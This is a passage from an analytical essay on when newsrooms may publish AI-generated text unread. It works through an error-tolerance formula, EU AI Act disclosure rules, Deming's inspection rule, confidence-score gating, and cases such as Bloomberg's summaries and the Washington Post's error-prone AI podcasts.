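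|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 9 | 83% |
| 20 | 98% |

If 10% of the 52 drafts contain a material error, about five are wrong. Two or three of those are published if the reporter spends four minutes checking each article, and three or four if the reporter spends two minutes. Nobody has measured the error rate or κ at Quartz, so the real numbers could be much better or worse.

The formula also overestimates how well someone can check text without opening the source, because they may miss a plausible wrong name even after 20 minutes of rereading.

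### What the law counts as human review

The EU's AI Act allows publishers to release AI-generated text without a human check, but Article 50(4) requires them to disclose that the text is AI-generated if it informs the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

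The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, despite some confusion over reports that the EU was delaying the AI Act. According to emailexpert, a trade news site, the delay covered only machine-readable marks in the output of AI systems already on the market, whose makers had until 2 December to add them. Companies that break the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

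The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on these rules on 20 July. They define public interest broadly, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists politics, justice, public health and financial developments among the subjects covered. For text to count as human-reviewed, someone has to examine its substance, including its facts, and superficial or automated checks are not enough, according to another law firm, William Fry. The public must also be able to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility.

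Redazione Zero would probably have to label its stories on such subjects, because its verifiers are AI systems. A second model like VG's would not be enough by itself to avoid the label either. A newsroom that reads one story in ten would presumably have to label the other nine. One that glances at each story for two minutes would struggle to argue that it had checked the facts.

If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved a text, the exemption no longer applies. An editor who approves an article and then has a model shorten it needs to check the shortened version too. Routine spelling and grammar corrections do not end the exemption, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

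The exemption depends on how a newsroom checks its text, and the newsroom doesn't have to show how many errors the check finds. Two newsrooms that examine every text properly could both publish without labels, even if one catches 90% of its errors and the other 40%. An editor who relies on the exemption still needs to measure d. A publisher that meets the labelling rule can also still face a defamation claim.

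In the United States, New York has come closest to a similar rule. In June 2026 its legislature passed the FAIR News Act, which would require news organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate news content. Unions representing actors and writers backed the bill (Manfredi, *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, 2026). The Senate approved it by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1 (The Post-Journal, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*, 2026), and it then went to Governor Kathy Hochul.

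In November, Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that AI answers may be inaccurate. According to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, she objected that the bill applied to all generative AI regardless of context, including artistic work, and might violate constitutional free-speech protections. The objection about artistic work would not apply to the FAIR News Act, which is limited to news. The free-speech objection still might, because the act specifies what news organisations must publish.

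## How low an error rate is low enough

The EU's AI Act sets rules for when publishers must label generated text, but it sets no limit on how often unchecked text may be wrong. A newsroom can work out its own limit by comparing three options for a finished text: publishing it unread, checking it first, or dropping it.

### Publish, check or drop

Publishing a text brings a benefit B, and dropping it is worth 0. An unchecked text has a probability p of containing a material error, which causes a loss L, so publishing it is worth B − pL on average. A check costs c and catches a share d of the errors, so a checked text is worth B − c − (1 − d)pL on average. This assumes that the editor repairs every error they find and that c includes the time spent on repairs.

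Publishing unread is better than checking when

B − pL > B − c − (1 − d)pL

B cancels out, and the rest simplifies to dpL < c. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average, so a check that costs more than this is a waste of money. Dividing both sides by dL gives

p < c/(dL)

Publishing the text unread must also be better than dropping it, which requires B > pL, or p < B/L. The error tolerance is the smaller of c/(dL) and B/L.

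The amounts in this example are hypothetical. An editor who costs $40 an hour spends three minutes on each text, so c is $2. The editor finds 80% of the material errors, so c/d is $2.50. If the text is worth at least $2.50, the tolerance depends only on the loss.

| Loss from one error, L | Error tolerance | Wrong texts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| $2,500 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
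| $25,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

The false report that a restaurant had closed cost $2,510, so it belongs in the middle row. The news site paid only $10 of that. If it used $10 as L, it would calculate a tolerance of 25%, about 250 times too high.

Now suppose that L is $250 and each text is worth $10 to its readers.

| Error rate, p | Publish unread | Check, then publish | Drop | Best choice |
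|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $8.75 | $7.75 | $0 | Publish unread |
| 5% | −$2.50 | $5.50 | $0 | Check |
| 20% | −$40 | −$2 | $0 | Drop |

Checking is the best choice for error rates from 1% to 16%. Above 16%, so many errors get past the editor that even the checked texts do more harm than good.

If L is $25,000, checking is the best choice only for error rates from 0.01% to 0.16%. A text with a 1% error rate is worth −$42 even after the check. The newsroom could drop it or pay for a better check. If spending twice as long on the check raised the catch rate to 99%, the text would be worth $3.50.

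### When checking is expensive

In the first condition, c/(dL) rises as a check costs more or catches fewer errors. Oddly, this seems to make a costly or ineffective check a reason to publish text unread.

Checking a generated claim that a local builder is about to go bankrupt takes four hours of phone calls, which cost $160. Such checks find half of the errors, and each false claim published costs $25,000. By the first condition alone, the newsroom could publish these claims unchecked if no more than 1.28% were wrong. That limit is 128 times the tolerance for an equally harmful text that an editor can check in three minutes.

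The second condition prevents this. If the claim is worth $10 to readers, B/L is 0.04%. At an error rate of 1%, publishing it unread is worth −$240 and checking it first is worth −$275, so dropping the claim, which loses nothing, is better than either. When a text is hard to check and dangerous if wrong, a newsroom should not normally publish it at all.

The exception is a text that benefits readers greatly. If the claim were worth $1,000 to readers, publishing it without a check would be worth $750, slightly more than the $715 from checking it first. The USGS makes a similar choice when it accepts some false earthquake alarms.

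Partial checks do not solve the problem either. Suppose an editor has time to check only 10 of a text's 40 claims. This takes a quarter of the time a full check would, but if one claim is wrong, the editor is also only a quarter as likely to find it. Both c and d fall to a quarter, so c/d and the tolerance stay the same, but more errors reach readers than with a full check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) warns against treating a partial audit as proof that a whole text is reliable, and recommends either checking more as the number of claims grows or generating shorter texts. Shorter texts usually contain fewer errors and take less time to check.

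*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate output can become more expensive, because human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If editors caught only 40% of errors at an error rate of 1%, the tolerance for a $250 error would be 2% instead of 1%, and the newsroom should stop checking. That conclusion holds only if someone has measured the catch rate on texts with about as few errors as the newsroom's own.

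### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories have the same problem with the parts they buy. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for deciding whether to inspect them, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it. If inspecting a part costs k₁ and repairing a product that contains a bad part costs k₂, the factory should inspect every part when the share of bad parts is above k₁/k₂, and none when it is below. This rule is the same as the first condition when the check is perfect (d = 1).

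In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to replace in a finished set. The break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. The company still tested all 60 circuits in each set, which wasted nearly $18 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, while a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The break-even rate was 0.05%, so the store needed to check every transaction even though only 0.1% were wrong.

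Why not check half? If a newsroom reads a randomly chosen share s of its texts, the average cost per text is

pL + s(c − dpL)

Reading one more text always changes the total cost by the same amount, so it is worth reading either all of the texts or none. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), Deming called sampling a waste of money as a way of accepting shipments, and said it guaranteed that "some customers will get defective products."

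Sampling is also necessary to make sure that the error rate is stable. SPC for Excel points out that a factory must keep checking some of its parts for this reason even after it has stopped routine inspection. A newsroom needs these samples even more, because it has no final test and may never hear about most of its errors. Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product and that a bad part always makes it fail, so the factory finds every bad part before the product leaves.

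The rule also requires a stable process. Emmanuel Papadakis, a specialist in industrial inspection, notes that the rule assumes continuous monitoring and no batches from periods when the process was out of control. Deming hoped that factories would improve until they could stop inspecting, but in several of the cases Papadakis analysed, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. Generative models are not very stable in this sense, because their suppliers replace them and their error rates rise when the news changes quickly.

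### Releasing texts by confidence score

Deming's rule treats all the parts in a shipment alike, but a newsroom sometimes has reason to trust one text more than another. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern recognition program should decline to classify an item. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from declining. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.2, so the program should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be correct.

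In a newsroom, declining means sending the text to an editor. Let q be the probability that this particular text contains a material error. The newsroom should publish the text unread if q is below c/(dL), the same formula as before with q in place of p. If a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and a published error costs $250, the newsroom needs to be more than 99% confident that the text has no material error before publishing it unread.

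A good score can save a lot of work. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 texts contain an error. Having an editor read them all costs $2,000, and the ten errors the editor misses cost another $2,500, for a total of $4,500. If the editor can use a score to pick out 600 texts with only three errors among them, and reads just the other 400, the checks cost $800 and the errors that reach readers cost about $3,100. The total is $3,900, and the editor works for 20 hours instead of 50.

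Chow's rule works only if the confidence score is accurate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns against using it when the scores are estimates, as a language model's always are.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested several kinds of confidence score on a small open model that answered questions, mostly about a supplied passage. The best score came from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Using that score, they could release 62% of the answers, with 95% of the released answers correct. On six sets of questions unlike the classifier's training questions, they could release only 21% at that accuracy, even after choosing a new threshold. With the original threshold, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%.

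No threshold on the model's stated confidence produced a group of answers that was even 90% correct, though a larger model's stated confidence might be more reliable. Most newsrooms use commercial models whose internal activity they cannot see, so they would have to rely on scores that need only the text. With those scores, they could have released at most 0.4% of the unfamiliar answers at 95% accuracy. Even 95% would be far too low for a newsroom that tolerates a 1% error rate.

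Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, used a tolerance of 1% for tasks with financial documents. When the models gave no confidence score, a person had to check everything. When the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, a person had to check 49% of the output, and the errors in the rest stayed within the tolerance in 17 of 20 cases. However, the scores were nearly useless for summaries. A correct statement scored higher than an incorrect one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

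Agreement among several models is not a reliable score either, because their errors overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### Bloomberg's summaries

Bloomberg began putting AI-generated summaries at the top of its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a *New York Times* story quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans, according to *The Washington Times* (2025).

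In a statement reproduced in Siegler's *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem*, Bloomberg replied that it publishes thousands of articles a day and that "currently 99 percent" of the summaries meet its standards. Bloomberg added that journalists can remove a summary before or after publication, but this does not establish that somebody reads every summary first.

Bloomberg did not give the number of summaries. At an assumed 3,000 a day for 70 days, there would be 210,000. If 1% fell short, that would be 30 a day and 2,100 in total, compared with 36 known corrections. If those 36 were the only material errors, the error rate would be 0.017%, nearly 60 times lower than 1%.

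The true rate of material errors is probably between them. The 1% may include clumsy summaries that need no correction. But corrections leave out errors that nobody noticed or reported, and a journalist may remove a bad summary without explaining why. The Washington Times found a summary that Bloomberg had taken down for an unspecified "inaccuracy". If Bloomberg corrected only 2% of its errors, as the newspapers in Maier's survey did, 36 corrections would imply 1,800 errors.

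The journalist who wrote an article could probably check its summary in about a minute. At $60 an hour, checking 3,000 summaries a day would cost $3,000. If 1% of the summaries contain errors, all of them material, and the journalists catch 90% of these, the checks prevent 27 material errors a day at $111 each. If only a tenth of the errors are material, each material error prevented costs $1,111.

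Many of Bloomberg's readers make financial decisions, so a wrong date for a tariff could easily cost them more than $1,111 in total. A wrong detail in the summary of a restaurant review probably would not. On these assumptions, Bloomberg should have someone check the summaries of market news, but it could publish many of the others without a human check.

The second condition is stricter here than it looks, because the article appears with or without the summary, so B is only the value of the summary itself. If the summary saves 500 readers 15 seconds each, and their time is worth $20 an hour, B is about $42. With a loss of $5,000 per error, an unchecked summary is worth publishing only if the error rate is below 0.8%. Siegler objects to introducing the summaries so widely if they fail "even 1% of the time". The objection is right for a summary with those values, but a 1% failure rate might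 be acceptable if each error cost $250.

### When nobody knows the error rate

The calculation for Bloomberg depends on an error rate that outsiders can only guess, and many newsrooms know little more about their own tools. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* reports that journalists often rely on what one data journalist calls "vibe checks". IRE's *Inside The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit* (2025) explains that *The New York Times* built a system for evaluating AI-generated copy because a prompt that works on five articles may fail on the next 50. Five articles without an error rule out only error rates above about 45%.

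A newsroom that is unsure of the error rate p should use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose it is 90% sure that the rate is 0.5% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. The weighted average is 1.45%. If the newsroom's tolerance is 1%, it should check its texts, even though the most likely rate is only 0.5%.

The newsroom should also find out which error rate is correct. Reading 100 texts at $2 each costs $200. At an error rate of 10%, an editor who catches 80% of errors is almost certain to find at least one and will usually find about eight. At 0.5%, the editor will probably find none. If the newsroom expects to produce 10,000 more texts and each error costs $250, knowing the correct rate saves it about $9,000 on average compared with checking everything. Deming's all-or-none rule doesn't apply here, because learning the error rate from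 a sample can be worth far more than catching the errors in it.

Proving that the error rate is below the tolerance takes more work, especially when the two are close. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) studied a system in which one model answers financial questions and a second model scores the answers and triggers revisions. They allowed an error rate of 5% among the answers released without a human check.

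Using the second model's scores to decide which answers to release did not work. Rules that released an answer after several high scores in a row covered 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong, which was above the limit. Rules that required several perfect scores in a row met the limit but released at most 1.3% of the answers.

Cho and Sun then accepted a release rule only if answers already marked right or wrong gave strong statistical evidence that the rule met the limit. With 1,000 marked answers, no rule qualified in 27 of 30 trials, so the system released an average of 2.5% of new answers. With 5,000, it released 24%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong in both cases, so the larger sample provided enough evidence to release more answers but did not make them more accurate.

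The number of answers people must judge grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance. In a simulation with a tolerance of 10%, a system with a 5% error rate needed 600 judgements, while one with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth.

It is hard to prove that a system meets a very low tolerance, even if it makes no errors. By the 3/n rule, a newsroom would have to read about 30,000 texts without finding an error to show that a system meets a tolerance of 0.01%. At $2 per text, that would cost $60,000, and a new version of the model could make the result obsolete. When an error would cost $25,000, a newsroom can therefore rarely justify unchecked publication by sampling alone. It would also need a system that restricts what the text can say, such as a template filled with reliable data.

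### When errors come in bunches

The formula uses an average error rate, but a single fault can affect hundreds of stories at once. If every error causes the same loss, the average loss doesn't change when errors come in bunches. Forty errors every quarter cause the same total loss as 400 errors in one quarter out of ten.

Bunching makes the error rate easy to underestimate, since nine quarters out of ten look perfect. A newsroom can allow for this by adding an estimate for faults it has not yet seen. Suppose it publishes 4,000 stories a quarter and estimates a 5% chance of a fault that spoils 200 of them before someone stops the system. That adds an average of ten wrong stories, or 0.25%. If the tolerance is 1%, that leaves 0.75% for ordinary errors. Stopping the system twice as fast would halve the allowance for faults.

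Bunching matters much more if losses grow faster than the number of errors, as they may when readers begin to distrust everything an outlet publishes. Suppose the first error in a quarter costs $250 and each later one costs $10 more than the one before. Forty errors every quarter then cost $17,800 a quarter. Four hundred errors in one quarter out of ten, with none in the other nine, cost $898,000, or an average of $89,800 a quarter. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the average loss is about five times as high when the errors are bunched.

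The newsroom should then compare the cost of a check with the loss from the next error, not the average error. Suppose it publishes 10,000 texts a quarter with an error rate of 0.5%. If it checks none of them, 50 errors reach readers, and the last one costs $740. An editor who catches 80% of errors has to read 250 texts to prevent one, at a cost of $500. Checking is therefore worthwhile until the next error would cost less than $500. That happens when about 26 errors remain, after the editor has read about 6,000 of the 10,000 texts. When each additional error costs more than the one before, checking some of the texts can be better than checking all or none.

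Growing output has a similar effect. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so it approves 50% more harmful applications. A newsroom that tripled its output could likewise publish more errors despite a lower error rate. If each text passes both conditions and each error does the same harm, the additional benefit outweighs the additional errors. But if each error does more harm as errors accumulate, the newsroom has to lower its tolerance as it publishes more.

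Different newsrooms can also make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more when models come from the same developer. Forecasting is different from reporting, but if many outlets use similar models, a reader who checks one outlet against another may find the same mistake in both. An outlet may therefore set L too low if it assumes that readers will see the correct version elsewhere.

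### Is accuracy a duty?

Some journalists would reject the whole calculation. They might say that a newspaper has a duty to tell the truth and cannot justify publishing falsehoods by showing that checking would have cost $2 more than it was worth.

Maier's surveys suggest that no newspaper has ever fulfilled this duty if it means never publishing an error. A more reasonable duty is to take proper care, which requires someone to decide how much is enough.

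Editors already put a price on errors, even if they never write it down. Suppose an editor checks each text for three minutes, when a 30-minute check would catch every error but cost $18 more. If 1% of the texts contain an error and the short check misses a fifth of those errors, the longer check would prevent one more error in every 500 texts, at an extra cost of $9,000. An editor who stops after three minutes has in effect decided that an error costs less than $9,000, and writing that figure down would let other people challenge it.

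The objection is much stronger when the people who bear the loss are not the people who get the benefit. For example, a publisher might generate a series of items about minor court cases. Each item provides mild entertainment worth 10 cents to each of 1,000 readers, so B is $100. One in 100 items names the wrong person, who loses $5,000. A check costs $60 and catches 80% of the errors. Publishing unread is worth $50 per item and checking first is worth $30, so the rule favours publishing unread. After 1,000 items, ten innocent people have each lost $5,000.

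Adding up the dollars does not make this fair to those ten people, who did not agree to the risk. A larger audience would improve the total without helping them. The rule therefore needs a limit that applies regardless of audience size. If an error could seriously harm an identifiable person, the newsroom should check the text properly or drop it, even when the formula favours publishing it without a human check.

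This limit also has a drawback. The Los Angeles County homicide notices name real people, and the *Los Angeles Times* has suspended that project once because it was too much work. If an editor had to verify every notice, the newspaper might have to suspend it again.

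## Which texts qualify, and how permission is given and withdrawn

Checking every homicide notice might not take much work. An editor who spends a minute comparing each notice with the coroner's record could check 1,000 notices over a year in about 17 hours. The check would catch a wrong name that the software had introduced, though not a mistake in the record itself.

The table uses similar reasoning to rate eight common kinds of text. The ratings apply when a template system writes the first three and a generative model writes the rest. They are rough, and a newsroom that has measured its own error rates and losses should use those figures instead.

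| Kind of text | Verifiability | Loss from an error | Need for speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match results | High, with an official feed | Low | Moderate | Publish unread |
| Earnings figures | High | Moderate, but higher for very small companies | High | Publish unread, but hold extreme values |
| Earthquake alerts | Low in the first minute, high an hour later | Moderate | Very high | Publish unread once a second source confirms the shaking |
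| Summaries of a finished article | High for the reporter who wrote it | Depends on the article | Low | The reporter checks |
| Translations | High, but only for someone who knows both languages | Depends on the article | Usually low | Publish routine articles unread and check the rest |
| Finance explainers | Medium | High | None | Someone who knows the subject checks |
| Crime reports | Medium at best | Very high | Moderate | Check properly or drop |
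| Health advice | Low | Very high | Low | A qualified person checks, or drop |

A person should check summaries before they are published, even though a model that shortens a finished article is unlikely to invent anything. The check costs so little that it is worth doing at almost any error rate. If a reporter on $60 an hour spends 30 seconds on a summary and finds 90% of the errors, and each published error costs $1,000, the tolerance is about one wrong summary in 1,800. Skipping the check saves money only if errors are rarer than that.

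Finance explainers are not urgent, and people read them for years. An hour of a specialist's time might cost $100, or a fifth of a cent per reader if 50,000 people read the explainer. Health advice is harder to check because a claim can match its source and still be wrong for the reader. For example, a parent might give a child a dose that is correct for adults.

### Earthquake alerts

Quakebot's false earthquake reports seem a weak reason to have a person check earthquake alerts before publication. An editor approved at least three of the false reports, so the check delayed real alerts without stopping those false ones.

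Suppose 100,000 people see each alert, and one alert in 100 is false. A true alert is worth 10 cents to each person, or $10,000 in total, and loses half its value every ten minutes. A false alert does $1 of harm to each person by frightening them, or $100,000 in total.

| What happens before publication | Value lost to the delay | Loss prevented, on average |
|---|---|---|
| An editor takes five minutes and stops 30% of false alerts | $2,900 | $300 |
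| A program waits one minute for reports of shaking and stops 90% | $670 | $900 |

On these numbers, the editor's check does more harm than good, but the program's check is worth the delay. If no reports arrive within the minute, the draft should go to an editor.

The case for publishing without a human check depends on readers losing something by waiting. Nobody needs to know within a minute about a magnitude 3 earthquake that caused only light shaking, so an editor can check that report in the morning. A newsroom could skip the check only for earthquakes strong enough that people would want to phone their relatives.

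### Translations

Only someone who reads both languages can check a translation, but for them it is easy. Suppose a bilingual editor spends ten minutes on each article, which costs $8, and finds 80% of the material errors. Suppose also that each translation is worth $50 to its readers and that 1% of translations contain an error.

| Article | Loss from an error | Publish unread | Check, then publish |
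|---|---|---|---|
| New opening hours at a library | $250 | $47.50 | $41.50 |
| A teacher's trial for theft | $25,000 | −$200 | −$8 |

The newsroom should publish the translated library article without a human check. An editor's check is not enough for the trial article, because the editor misses one error in five and a single dropped word can turn "was not convicted" into "was convicted". The newsroom should either add a second bilingual reader or leave that article in its original language.

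A fair objection is that readers can translate any web page in their browser, so withholding a translation may only send them to another unchecked one. That reduces both the benefit of publishing and the harm the newsroom adds. I still think the verdict holds, because readers who use a browser's translator know a machine is involved, whereas a newspaper that prints a translation under its own name is vouching for it.

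A program can make unread translations safer by checking that every number and name in the original also appears in the translation. It would need a list of names that change between languages, such as Cologne and Köln, and it would not detect a missing "not".

### Three competing policies

Few newsrooms sort their texts this way. Most apply one policy to everything that a generative model writes.

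Schibsted's policy is that a person always checks the text. "Generally we always have a human in the loop," Johanna Johansson told Trattner, adding that this had always been a firm principle. The best reason for the policy is that it works even when a newsroom doesn't know how often its model is wrong. It also makes somebody answerable for each text.

The drawback of this policy is that some stories go unpublished, as AP's reports on obscure companies would have. How well it works also depends on who does the checking. The reporters in Bergen check summaries of their own articles. DuMont, a publisher in Cologne, now fills regional editions of a newspaper with the work of "Digital Content Specialists", who use AI to find local topics and assemble articles about them. *„Mogelpackung“* (Schneider, 2026) describes one such article, from early October, about a school in Siegburg that offers lessons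 with horses. The photograph, from a national news agency, showed five chickens, and the caption said that looking after the chickens was also part of the programme. Someone at the newspaper presumably saw the page, but a reporter who had visited the school would have been much more likely to object.

A person can also read a text carefully and miss what is wrong with it. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist. According to Tobitt, the outlet became suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match.

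Financial news agencies let software publish their fastest headlines without a human check. The case for automation is strong here because the headlines lose value so quickly. If a headline is worth $100 to traders in its first second and nothing after ten, a ten-second check leaves it worthless. The buyers are also professionals who know how the service works.

When a headline must go out too fast for a person to check it, the agency still has to choose between publishing and dropping it. The error tolerance is therefore B/L, the benefit of a correct headline divided by the loss from a wrong one. If a wrong headline costs traders $100,000, a headline worth $100 is worth publishing only when fewer than one in 1,000 are wrong. Software that copies a number from a fixed place in a press release may achieve that. A generative model that interprets the release probably would not, even if it were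 just as fast.

Technology companies, by contrast, tend to release an unfinished product, label it as a trial and improve it in use. Vineet Khosla, who worked on Apple's Siri and Uber's maps before becoming chief technology officer of the *Washington Post*, argues for this approach in *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*, an interview with Morrissey. He thinks news organisations aim for perfection because they were so successful in print, where a mistake is permanent, whereas engineers are used to getting things slightly wrong and trying again. While publishers hesitate, readers leave for platforms that employ no journalists but are more pleasant to use.

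This argument has some merit. No internal test can establish whether people want a new product, and a newspaper that waits until it is certain may have no readers left. Khosla also argues that readers can protect themselves, because someone who loses money by relying on a bad AI-written financial report will go elsewhere.

That works for faults readers notice, such as a dull report or one without analysis, but not for an invented quotation, because the reader has no reason to doubt it and will not connect it with any later loss. The *Post* tested the policy within weeks of the interview.

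### The *Washington Post*'s podcasts

On 10 December 2025 the *Post* announced Your Personal Podcast, a feature of its mobile app that makes a separate audio programme for each listener from *Post* articles, based on what that person has read. Listeners can change the topics, the length and the artificial hosts. In *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, Bailey Kattleman, the *Post*'s head of product, told Chappell (2025) that one language model turns an article into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads the result.

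Tani (2025), in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reported that within 48 hours of the podcasts' release, *Post* staff had flagged mispronounced names, invented or misattributed quotations, and comments that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". One editor wanted the tool withdrawn immediately and pointed out that the White House had just launched a website attacking journalists, including for stories that had needed corrections.

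The *Post* had known about the problem. Three days later, Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, published the results of the *Post*'s internal tests. In three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompt (the instructions given to the model) were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes" without adding risk. The product review team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, labelling them as unfinished and working through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

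The failure rate is higher than the share of scripts with a material error, perhaps much higher. Testers had to rate each script as publishable or not. To collect as many problems as possible, they were told to fail a script "as a precaution" when in doubt, so an awkward phrase could have been enough to fail one.

But the product does badly even on the generous assumption that only one failed script in ten contained a material error. That would mean about 7% to 8% of all scripts had one. At a 7% error rate, 30% of five-script episodes would contain at least one material error. If each episode is worth 50 cents, publishing is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about $1.40, counting the harm to the listener, the person misquoted and the *Post*.

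If the scripts in the tests had already passed the second model, the result also suggests that this kind of check works poorly. VG also uses a second model, but a journalist sees the text afterwards.

In its defence, the company said this is how digital products develop. A spokesperson told TheWrap, in *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, that the podcast was clearly labelled as a beta, or trial version, and that products launch fully only if they prove "successful for the customer". A product manager at a rival news organisation told Tani that personalisation is among the features users request most often, but Craig Robertson of the Reuters Institute said its research keeps finding that people don't want personalised news, because they worry about missing important stories.

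Success with customers is the wrong test for accuracy. Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* reports that the *Post*'s quality score covered factual accuracy and attribution, but also the tone of the voices and how engaging the podcast was. If the *Post* added these together, a lively episode with an invented quotation could have scored well.

The label doesn't help much either. In a note in the app, the newspaper advises listeners to "verify information" against the source articles, which moves the work of checking to them. If 10,000 listeners each spent two minutes on this, it would take 333 hours in total. Most of them are probably driving or washing up while they listen, so they can't easily check.

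The *Post* might have avoided this by checking the scripts before personalising them. If it makes one script per article and reuses it for every listener, an editor could check 100 scripts at two minutes each in a little over three hours. That would not work if the model rewrites the script for each pair of hosts.

It could also have offered the podcasts only to its own staff until the failure rate came down. A public release could show whether people liked the product, but the testers had already found the scripts unreliable. The review had also concluded that the obvious way to improve them would probably not work, which left little reason to release the product first and improve it while people used it.

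The *Post* kept its AI podcasts going when it laid off more than a third of its employees early in 2026, including more than 300 of about 800 in the newsroom. Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs* reports that the newspaper lost nearly all of its audio department and cancelled its main human-made podcast, which had reached almost half a million listeners a month. In May, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026) still described the newspaper as experimenting with personalised AI podcasts, and McQuarrie (2026), in *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences*, described the feature as available on 4 June. Museum of Failure's *Washington Post AI podcasts* claims that the owner, Jeff Bezos, ended it, but gives no date or evidence, so I would trust the May and June accounts. None of these sources gives a later failure rate. The scripts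 may have improved a good deal as the models did, but listeners have no way to tell.

Business Insider was more cautious. By the time of the *Post*'s launch, it had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories, all overseen by editors, and had made one minor correction. Starting this way is sensible, but a trial that small cannot rule out an error rate of one in three.

### A procedure for giving permission

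The *Post* measured its failure rate, which many newsrooms don't do, but no one was required to act on the result. A newsroom can avoid this by agreeing in advance what it will do at each failure rate.

1. The newsroom gives permission for one task, such as 100-word summaries of amateur soccer reports. The permission names the model, its version, the prompt and the source material, and it doesn't extend to summaries of council meetings.
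2. Before anyone sees a result, an editor outside the product team sets the limit, using the tolerance formula.
3. During a trial, a person compares every text with its source before publication. Someone also plants a few errors to find out how many the checkers miss.
4. If the system passes, its texts go out unread, and a person reads a random sample of them afterwards.
5. If the sample contains too many errors, the software returns to full checking by itself.
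6. After any change of model or prompt, the permission lapses and a new trial begins.

Suppose the newsroom produces 100 of these soccer summaries a day. A check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and a wrong score costs $125, so the limit is a 2% error rate. How long should the trial last?

With 300 texts, the newsroom could allow only one error and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. A good system, with a true error rate of 0.5%, would fail this trial 44% of the time. With 600 texts, the newsroom could allow six errors, and the same system would pass 97% of the time. The longer trial takes six days, but it adds no work if the newsroom would have checked those texts anyway.

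After release, a person reads ten summaries a day, or about 300 a month. As soon as a month's sample contains a fifth error, people go back to checking every summary.

| True error rate | Chance of returning to full checking within a month |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 5% | Over 99% |

Checking the sample costs $20 a day, compared with $200 for checking everything, but it reveals problems more slowly. If the error rate jumped to 5%, checkers would find the fifth error after about ten days, and by then about 50 wrong summaries would have gone out. The newsroom could read 50 summaries a day in the first week of release, when surprises are most likely, and cut the sample later.

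A few events should stop unread publication immediately, even if there have been fewer than five errors. One is a false statement that could seriously harm an identifiable person. Another is a confirmed complaint about an error, because ignoring a warning carries legal risk.

The return to full checking has to be automatic because people find reasons to keep publishing without it. A product team that has spent months on a tool will want one more week to fix it. The rule should also let the newsroom stop without calling a meeting, even on a Saturday night. The newsroom can always give permission again after a new trial.

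Rules about model changes are the hardest to enforce, because the supplier often decides when to change the model. A newsroom should pay for a fixed version where it can. Otherwise it could run the same 50 old match reports through the model every night and have a program count the wrong scores. A sudden rise would be a reason to suspect a new version, but an unchanged count wouldn't rule one out, because 50 texts are too few to reveal a small change.

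This procedure suits texts with an error tolerance of around 1% or more. AP did much the same thing before it published its earnings stories without a human check, but it used a template system that it could repair. For crime reports and health advice, the tolerance is too low for any affordable trial to test.

### The Politico arbitration

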